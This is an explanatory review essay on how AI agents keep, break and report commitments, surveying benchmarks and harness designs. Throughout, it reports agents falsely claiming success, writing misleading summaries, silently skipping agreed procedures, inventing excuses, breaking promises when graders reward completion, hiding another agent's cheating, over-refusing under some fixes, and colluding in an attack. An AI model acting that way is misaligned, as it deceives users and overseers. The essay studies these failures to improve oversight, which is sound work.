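Rates of false success claims vary widely across robotics tests. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts to control a robot, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A separate model could recognise most of these false claims from only the final images the agents had received. The agents therefore often had evidence of failure, although this doesn't show that they recognised it. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agent configurations falsely claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts.

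Developers also examine this behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic reports measurements of "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarizes a coding transcript containing failures that a user would probably miss. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in about three quarters of its incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

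The contrast may arise because a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, while an unopened file leaves nothing there. To report that it didn't open a file, the agent has to compare what it read with what the user asked it to read.

Anthropic has also described failures in its own day-to-day use of Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an unofficial summary of the system card, describes a review of 886 internal sessions in which the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

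OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of behaviour, so the overall drop doesn't show whether Astra makes fewer false claims of completion.

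## Promises agents cannot keep, and who can release them

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to remind him to pay the rent tomorrow, and it answers, "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am." Like many assistants, this one runs only when the user sends a message, so no reminder arrives.

The reporting commitment can't help this user, because an assistant that won't run tomorrow can't report that it failed to send the reminder. Unless the user writes again, the assistant can tell him it won't send the reminder only in the reply where it makes the promise.

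### Whether anything backs the promise

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a feasibility test to Singh's social commitments. A promise is empty if no sequence of actions available to the assistant could fulfil it at the promised time. This depends only on the assistant's tools and when it runs, so a developer can check it from a single reply, without waiting to see what happens.

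A promise can fail the test in three ways:

- **Capability:** the assistant has no means of performing the action. It promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- **Temporal:** the action falls at a time when the assistant won't be running, and nothing can wake it. The rent reminder is an example.
- **Agentive:** someone else has to act, and the assistant can't give them the task. It says that a colleague will call back, much as Friday volunteered Tambe for a talk.

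An assistant with a reminder tool can keep a promise to remind the user, but only if it calls the tool. The researchers call a promise anchored if the assistant calls a suitable tool in the same turn, and unanchored if it doesn't. They check only that the call exists, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count as anchored. They also count false claims to have already acted, such as "Reminder set" when the assistant set none.

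The study tested four open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 293 new or adapted requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery and remembering something for the next conversation. Each model answered every request in five setups. In the main condition, the instructions didn't mention whether the assistant would run again. A response failed if it contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim.

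| Setup | What the assistant can arrange | Failed responses |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | Nothing | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | Reminders and later tasks | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | Notes for later conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and support tickets | Action by a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their responses contained an empty promise and 8.7% a false claim. In another 41.2%, the models honestly declined or told users how to get the result themselves, so they often recognised what they couldn't do.

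The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. The models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but only 18.8% of requests to monitor something, averaged over a general assistant and a customer-service assistant. The researchers wrote almost all the memory requests from templates because their sources contained few. On requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%.

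The customer-service assistant failed less often than the general one (30.6% with no tools), but 27.3% of its promises were on behalf of other people it had no means of committing, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. An assistant that speaks for a company apparently makes promises on the company's behalf.

With no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses and never falsely claimed to have acted. It declined most of the requests. With a scheduler, it often asked a question before setting anything up, and it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored, compared with 7.6% for the smaller models. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies in this study, including its own.

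### What the fixes cost

The researchers tried three remedies on the smaller models. The simplest added a few facts to the instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A "capability card" went further by instructing the model to call the right tool at once or admit that it couldn't help. In the last, an automatic checker reviewed each finished reply, and the model rewrote any that failed.

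A model could avoid every empty promise by refusing everything, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that a model declined. The table applies their reported changes to the original rates. When a model had no tools, every request was impossible, so over-refusal could not occur.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
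|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about when the assistant runs | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The facts helped only when the assistant could do nothing. Knowing that it wouldn't run between messages didn't prompt a model to use its scheduler. The card more than doubled over-refusal, because models began to decline reminders they could have set.

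Rewriting looks best, but it changes only the wording of the reply. A user who asked for a reminder learns that the assistant hasn't set one, but still doesn't get the reminder, even if a scheduler was available. The comparison also favours rewriting because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so it could miss the same failures twice.

The checker tends to report too many failures. Measured against 400 human labels, it caught 92% of the failures, but the annotators agreed with only 69% of the failures it flagged. It usually went wrong by treating an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Even if every flag of this kind was wrong, the smaller models still failed in at least 31.5% of responses with no tools.

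Empty promises were rare in older conversations. In 49,368 ChatGPT replies from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged about 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, and a human reviewer confirmed only 7 of the 49 examined. Few of those users had asked ChatGPT to do anything later. The problem matters more as people ask assistants to monitor and follow up on things.

### Promises that agents could have kept

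An agent can also break a promise it could have kept. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then reads them all with one batch command. Shin's test, BS-Bench, compares agents' logs with what they agreed to do.

Six models read none of the files individually in any of the 60 sessions with the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and broke it every time. But Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't obviously rule out a batch command. When the wording explicitly forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied fully, while GPT-4o didn't comply at all. These are also older models. The results better support the claim that agents treat a procedure as optional unless someone insists on it than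 the claim that they never follow one.

Convenience explains some of this, since average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7% without the batch tool. Yet agents also skipped a required step when there was no such shortcut. They masked personal details before analysing a document in only 4% of sessions when asked to, but recorded reasons for their decisions in 97% when asked to. Shin suggests that training rewards what appears in the text, such as a written reason, and ignores the order of the agent's work.

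In Jennings's terms, the agent keeps the goal of checking the files but drops the agreed recipe without saying so. The user is unlikely to notice. When nine people read only the agents' text, their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Shin argues that no one could identify such sessions reliably from the text alone, but the proof assumes that the text carries no information about the relevant part of the agent's behaviour. Language-model judges did somewhat better than chance.

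Other promises fail because the agent forgets them. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right moment. Agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, they choose an everyday activity and decide whether any earlier task is now due. Some cues for these tasks appear only if the agent checks a source such as its email.

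Liu and Gabriel score agents on both the due tasks they perform and the needless actions they avoid. The best of eight arrangements let an agent switch on periodic prompts to check its sources. That arrangement averaged 65.1% across eight models, with GPT-5.4 reaching 79.1%. No arrangement completed more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, or more than half of those that changed after the agent first heard about them. The test week contained only seven carried-over tasks, so the completion rates for them are rough.

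More checking didn't solve the problem. An orchestrator with three subagents made 1,661 checks across the eight models and scored 45.2%, while single agents made 106 and scored 60.0%. *TriggerBench* (2026) points to a similar gap between remembering and acting, since models could retrieve facts almost perfectly from 100,000-token texts when asked but were much worse at acting on them unprompted.

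An agent that forgets a task can't report dropping it, and joint intentions theory would treat that agent like the driver who got bored.

### Who may cancel a promise

Sometimes an agent remembers a promise but is told not to keep it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put an assistant in a simulated workplace channel. In one case, Alice asks it to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and it agrees. Before the agenda is ready, someone calls off the booking.

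Wei and colleagues call the power to cancel "standing". Alice has it because the assistant made the promise to her. Anyone she names to decide for her also has it, as does anyone the operator's policy authorises. Seniority alone doesn't confer it, so Alice's manager may lack standing over a booking that a junior colleague can cancel. If a colleague merely reports that Alice has cancelled, the assistant should ask her, and if he claims that the room is closed, it should check whether it is.

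The researchers based their results on 1,080 of 1,440 scripted episodes. They measured how often an assistant went ahead after a valid cancellation, and how often it dropped the promise without asking Alice after an invalid one. Half the episodes included a policy stating that only the requester or her delegate could cancel.

| Model | Dropped with no cancellation, no policy | Went ahead after a valid cancellation, without and with policy | Dropped after an invalid cancellation, without and with policy |
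|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% |

The second column shows how often assistants dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, since an assistant may just forget. Llama dropped promises about as often in this case as when the wrong person had cancelled. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's drops in the second column came from one faulty scenario, in which Alice asked for an announcement but never supplied its text. The last column includes cancellations by a manager only when there was a policy, because without one it was unclear whether a manager could cancel.

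Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often lost track of a cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B would tell Alice it wouldn't book the room, then book it a few turns later when the agenda was ready. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track but deferred to whoever spoke. Without a policy, they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with hints and automated notices, and usually asked Alice about them.

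Five of the six models also usually let a colleague who wasn't party to a promise reinstate it after Alice had cancelled it. In runs without a policy, these five obeyed the colleague's instruction to go ahead 67% to 100% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so 8% of the time.

To find out what the assistants were missing, the researchers gave them a running note that the assistant owed Alice the booking. The note reduced invalid releases for most models, but Gemma went ahead with the booking more often after valid cancellations (74%, up from 53%). The note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the researchers added valid cancellations to the note, Gemma's rate fell to 32%.

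Five of the models then kept such a record themselves. Qwen3.5-9B went ahead after 6% of valid cancellations, down from 67%. But without the policy, the models recorded 42% to 85% of invalid cancellations as valid, and then acted on them. The record and the policy worked best together, most clearly for GPT-6 Luna, which handled 83% of episodes correctly with both and 49% with the policy alone.

The channel was artificial, and only Alice answered questions. A real colleague who heard that the assistant was checking with Alice might have withdrawn his message.

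### Authority and mutual belief

Joint intentions theory handles part of Alice's case well. In Smith and Cohen's version, she can release the assistant by withdrawing her request, while a colleague's message counts only as evidence of what she wants. If the assistant believes the colleague, it may stop pursuing the booking but must tell Alice, who can correct any mistake. Without a policy, the assistants rarely did anything like this, telling Alice about her own delegate's cancellation in at most 19% of runs.

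Joint intentions theory doesn't cover who has the authority to release an agent from a commitment. Suppose an assistant has committed to booking a room for Alice, who then goes on leave and names Bob to decide about it. If Bob cancels, the assistant is released, even if Alice would still like the room. Under the theory, however, the commitment still holds, because the booking is still possible and Alice still wants it. A designer could make the commitment conditional on Bob's decision, but the theory doesn't determine whose decisions should count.

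Mutual belief cannot supply that authority either. If Bob has no authority to release anyone but convinces both Alice and the assistant that the company has cancelled the meeting, their commitment ends under the theory, because they mutually believe that the reason for it has gone. Bob has changed their beliefs without releasing anyone, and if he was wrong, Alice still needs a room.

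## Building the reporting commitment into language-model agents

Written records helped several of the assistants in the previous section keep their promises and act on valid cancellations. A developer who wants agents to report that a goal has ended could use a similar record, instruct the agents to report it, or train the model to do so. The choice depends partly on how much of the commitment a language model can hold by itself.

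### What a model can hold

Joint intentions theory starts from an agent's beliefs, and the simplest way to find out whether an agent believes it has finished a task is to ask it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes how Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped large tasks early and presented them as complete. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't. The model could evidently work out whether the goal had been met, though Greenblatt is unsure whether it had the unfinished work in mind when it stopped.

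*ANTE* (2026) has coding agents answer a similar question at every step. The agent predicts whether a hidden final check will pass if it continues with its current approach, and it is instructed not to answer no just because the task is unfinished. Like the theory, this distinguishes a goal that has not yet been achieved from one that never will be. A developer can then look for the step where the answer changes.

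Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the model's internal activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about its position in a small grid world, the state of a door, and whether it has the key. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tests probes on records that report success whether or not the agent's last step worked. The probes scored 0.74 to 0.79 at distinguishing steps that worked from steps that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the model's own output. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probes scored 1.00, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the output.

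A model can therefore contain the information that a step failed without using it. It is debatable whether this counts as a belief, because under the theory an agent that believed its goal was impossible would drop the goal. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outside developers.

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the harness stores it, so it is easier to have the harness supply a goal that survives a context reset than to find one in the model. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user can set a completion condition, and the software restores an unfinished goal when the user resumes the session. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a similar goal that the harness stores with the conversation.

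Drawing on two studies of teams and on their own experience, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that goals and plans can remain in place while their significance changes. For example, an instruction to migrate a refunds module may stay in the agents' file after the company has stopped offering refunds. In joint intentions theory, a persistent goal includes the agent's reason for having it, but neither product's guide describes a separate entry for the reason.

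Mutual belief is harder to test. A harness can record that a message reached every agent, but CooperBench showed that an agent can receive a message and carry on as if it hadn't. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which language models produced fewer clarifications and acknowledgements than people, and seemed to assume that the other party already understood. A developer could ask each agent what the others now know, then check whether its next actions fit its answer. This would test only two or three levels of belief, but agents rarely need more when ending a task.

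### Commitment, or only the right messages

People judge one another's commitments mainly by behaviour, and there is a reasonable case for judging machines the same way. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that intentions play in Cohen and Levesque's theory, and an observer could see several of them in an agent's behaviour. An agent with an intention looks for a way to achieve it, rejects conflicting intentions, and tracks whether its attempts succeed. If an agent does all this reliably, its teammates can predict its actions by treating it as committed.

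The objection is that the behaviour may depend on something other than the goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's promise-keeping depends on what it expects a grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) to reward. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training that had received no safety training.

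Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, in a task where keeping the promise meant failing. The first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For a version of the model from earlier in o3's training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

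The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise that a preference stated in the prompt was a test. They found a similar pattern when the model had to choose between falsifying a report and failing its task. The rates are for intermediate versions of o3, not a released product. But an observer who had seen only the second copy would have thought it trustworthy.

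The table lists some changes that could separate a committed agent from one that has only learned to write suitable messages.

| Change | Committed agent | Agent that only writes the right messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acknowledges its report. | Sends the report again or finds another route. | Carries on as if the report had arrived. |
| The others have already acknowledged the news. | Doesn't repeat it. | May send its usual report anyway. |
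| The report would reveal its own mistake. | Reports. | May leave out the mistake. |
| It comes to believe that graders prefer finished work to honest reports. | Reports as before. | Reports less often. |

A developer can test the first two by having the harness drop or duplicate messages. But a model that predicts a grader will look for this behaviour could pass both, so the last test is the most informative. It is also the hardest because it requires retraining the model.

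### Training

Training would be the best way to build in the commitment if it worked. A model with a general disposition to report could respond to events that no designer had listed, which GRATE* and STEAM could not do. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and a grader that can't easily check the work may reward work that only looks finished.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) documents a case of this. The researchers trained models to satisfy rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and used another model as the judge. As training continued, one model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had a judge regrade the answers and quote supporting text for each criterion, and they removed credit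 if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

Greenblatt thinks something similar explains his experience. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. The parts of a job that Opus 4.5 skipped tended to be those it was more likely to get wrong, and he guesses that training had rewarded it for leaving them out without comment. He doesn't think the model was deliberately sabotaging his work.

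This is one user's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks that were longer and harder than most. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He expected it to last longer on work that even experts find hard to judge.

The o3 results are more direct evidence about training, since the model's sensitivity to the grader grew during training. Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On a question of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

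Lapses can also have causes other than training incentives. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed various programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

Developers could reward honest reports of failure, and the 9% figure suggests that models would respond. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings. The model would then keep its commitment to report only while it predicted that someone would check.

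### Instructions

Instructions are easy to write, and a user can change them without retraining the model. But Guo and colleagues' tests showed that an instruction to report problems reduces concealment without eliminating it.

Greenblatt tried several stronger measures. He gave Claude a document with instructions to work thoroughly and resist stopping early, which it often ignored. A checklist to complete before exiting helped somewhat. A required review by a subagent helped more, although the agent sometimes answered the reviewer with excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. He then had the harness prevent the agent from exiting until it wrote that it had finished the task and the whole checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote this when it wasn't true.

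The required statement was a promise, and nothing checked it against the work. Adding more instructions doesn't necessarily help, either. Greenblatt found that a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6's results worse overall, because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks. The capability card that Tang and colleagues used against empty promises also made models refuse more of the requests they could have fulfilled.

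### A harness that holds the goal

Once a Claude Code user has set a goal, a second model reads the conversation after each turn and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. The harness clears a goal judged met or impossible, and the user can clear it at any time. These conditions are close to Cohen and Levesque's three grounds for dropping a goal, although only the user can drop a goal because it is irrelevant. The second model can't open files or run commands, so it can base its judgment only on what the working agent has brought into the conversation.

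In Codex, the agent may mark a goal complete only after comparing it with evidence such as files, tests and logs. Only the user or the system can pause or clear the goal, so the agent can't abandon it on its own. When the budget runs out, the agent should summarise its progress and any obstacles, and the harness doesn't count the goal as complete. However, as OpenAI describes it, the agent that does the work also compares the goal with the evidence.

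In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) propose a stricter arrangement, in which a step counts as done only when a separate check that the working agent cannot alter has accepted it and the harness has recorded the verdict in a tamper-evident log. The agent's own claim to have finished has no effect. The harness also reserves part of the budget so that an agent that uses up the rest can still write a handover.

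The check is the weak point. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 flawed checks in their own catalogue, all of which had already passed review. Some accepted work because what they were supposed to examine was missing. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations resembling those on its reference list, so it never examined an invented case cited to an unknown series of law reports. Another kind of flaw occurs when the agent supplies the value that the check relies on.

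After the researchers repaired the checks, the checks rejected all 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage, the same checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. Developers should therefore keep testing a check with faults that nobody considered when writing it.

A harness can also preserve a mistake. In a test scenario from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent must restore delivery of order notifications, but a misleading alert points it to the wrong destination. The goal loop can carry this unsupported premise from turn to turn until the agent declares the goal complete.

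### Three subagents and a missing interface

The numbers in this example are invented. Three subagents, A, B and C, spend an hour moving a company's software to a new payments library, each working on one module. At minute 10, A discovers that the new library has no interface for refunds, which all three modules need. If A doesn't report this, B and C may each waste the remaining 50 minutes, or 100 agent-minutes between them. A estimates a 0.9 chance that they won't find out for themselves. A message takes up 2 agent-minutes.

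By STEAM's communication rule, A should send a message when the expected waste from silence exceeds the message's cost:

```
Missing interface:       0.9 × 100  =  90    >  2    Send now
Skipped routine step:    0.9 × 1    =  0.9   <  2    Don't interrupt
```

The routine step might be updating a comment in the code. Skipping it doesn't justify an interruption, but A should still list the omission in its final report, where mentioning it takes almost no effort.

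The case for reporting the missing interface doesn't depend on precise estimates. A message would be worthwhile even if there were only a 3% chance that B and C wouldn't otherwise find out. If a false alarm wasted 10 agent-minutes, A should raise the alarm whenever it was more than 12% sure that the interface was missing. Waiting for a scheduled check-in would be worse than reporting at once, because Claude Code's first check-in on background work comes after 30 minutes by default, and B and C would have wasted 40 agent-minutes by then.

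OpenAI advises users to ask Codex for status updates that give the current checkpoint, what it has verified, what remains and whether anything is blocking it. A's message adds references to the log and a request for acknowledgement:

```
From:        Subagent A, minute 10
To:          Orchestrator, for B, C and the user
Goal:        Move all payments code to the new library
Status:      Blocked; impossible with library version 3.2
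Reason:      No refund interface, which all three modules need
Evidence:    Log entry 41 (version), log entry 42 (search, no match)
Finished:    4 of 20 files in A's module; tests pass (log entry 38)
Remaining:   16 files in A's module
Proposal:    Pause B and C; ask the user how to handle refunds
Reply:       Acknowledge by minute 12, or A will send this again
```

The orchestrator should not simply pass this on, because A may be wrong. Greenblatt found that agents often claimed a task was impossible when the obstacle wasn't clearly there. The orchestrator's check could run as follows:

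1. Open the cited log entries and confirm that A ran the search and found nothing.
2. Search the whole library independently, in case A looked in the wrong folder.
3. If the interface is missing, pause B and C and find out whether a newer version has one. If so, only the method has failed, and the migration can continue with that version.
4. Otherwise, ask the user. Only the user can decide to drop refunds or keep the old library for them.
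5. Keep A's report open until everyone has acknowledged it and the log shows that B and C have stopped.

The last step corrects a weakness in STEAM, where a pilot could end an activity in its own records without having told anyone.

The orchestrator also needs a way to check that the job is finished. A search for remaining calls to the old library would find none if a subagent had deleted the files that contained them. The harness should therefore keep its own list of files from the start. At the end, it should confirm that each file still exists and that the log shows an agent working on it, and run the tests itself.

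None of this helps if A finds the gap, writes a makeshift refund function and never mentions it. The harness then has no message to deliver, and the tests may still pass. Asking A at every step whether it still expects to meet the goal might reveal the problem, but only if A recognises it and answers honestly. A harness therefore can't entirely make up for a model that isn't disposed to report problems.

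### Proposals built on promises and commitments

In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) applies promise theory, which he proposed in 2004 for software that manages data centres. Its central rule is that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another, a rule Friday broke when it volunteered Tambe for a talk. Under this rule, an orchestrator could promise to check B's work and report what it finds, but it could not promise that B will finish.

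The theory also requires two promises for information to pass, one to offer it and one to accept it. This fits the CooperBench failures in which an agent explained its plans and its partner ignored them. Burgess is less helpful on what agents owe one another. He holds that an agent relying on a promise should plan for the promise to fail, and that an agent without such a plan has only its own policy to blame. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it would leave a user no grounds for complaint against an agent that falsely reported success.

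*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes storing each intention with its target, priority, permitted kinds of behaviour, and conditions for persisting and ending. The priorities would help fill a gap that Levesque and colleagues acknowledged in 1990, when they gave each goal a single fixed reason.

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) addresses the case of the driver who gets bored and leaves without signalling. In one example, an agent breaks a joint commitment to go to a party by not answering in the group chat, while two others remain committed. The logic can represent this as a violation, which joint intentions theory could not do.

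The available tests cover only parts of these designs. Wei and colleagues tested a record of promises with a policy on who could cancel them, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested checks on finished work. Neither group measured whether agents report, without being asked, that a shared goal has ended.

### One agent, or a team loyal to someone else

The company in the example could avoid the coordination problem by using one agent. If that agent discovered the missing interface at minute 10, it could stop, since nobody else would be working on the migration. Single agents also did better than pairs in CooperBench. But one agent might need three hours for the migration, and in OverclaimBench agents covered more of the files when they had to use subagents. Teams seem to make most sense for work that divides into independent parts, such as reviewing separate files.

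A single agent has no teammates to inform, but it must still report to the user. If the job outlasts the agent's context, the agent must also leave an accurate record for the session that continues the work, because that session will have only what the harness stored.

A more serious objection is that agents could be loyal to one another but not to their principal. Joint intentions theory requires members to keep one another informed about their goal, whatever it is. Subagents could fully meet this requirement while agreeing to pass off a makeshift refund function as part of the new library. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which agents meant to work in isolation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, as Smyth and colleagues recount.

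Agents can also leave a user uninformed without agreeing among themselves to do so. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had several agents work separately on the same problem, then asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was plainly cheating. The merging agent didn't clearly point this out, though it immediately said so when Greenblatt asked.

The design therefore has to include the user. A addresses its message to the user as well as to B and C, and the agents can pause the migration but can't abandon it. A user who received every message between the agents would probably stop reading them, so the harness should forward only news that the goal has ended or that an agent proposes to change it, and keep the rest in the log.
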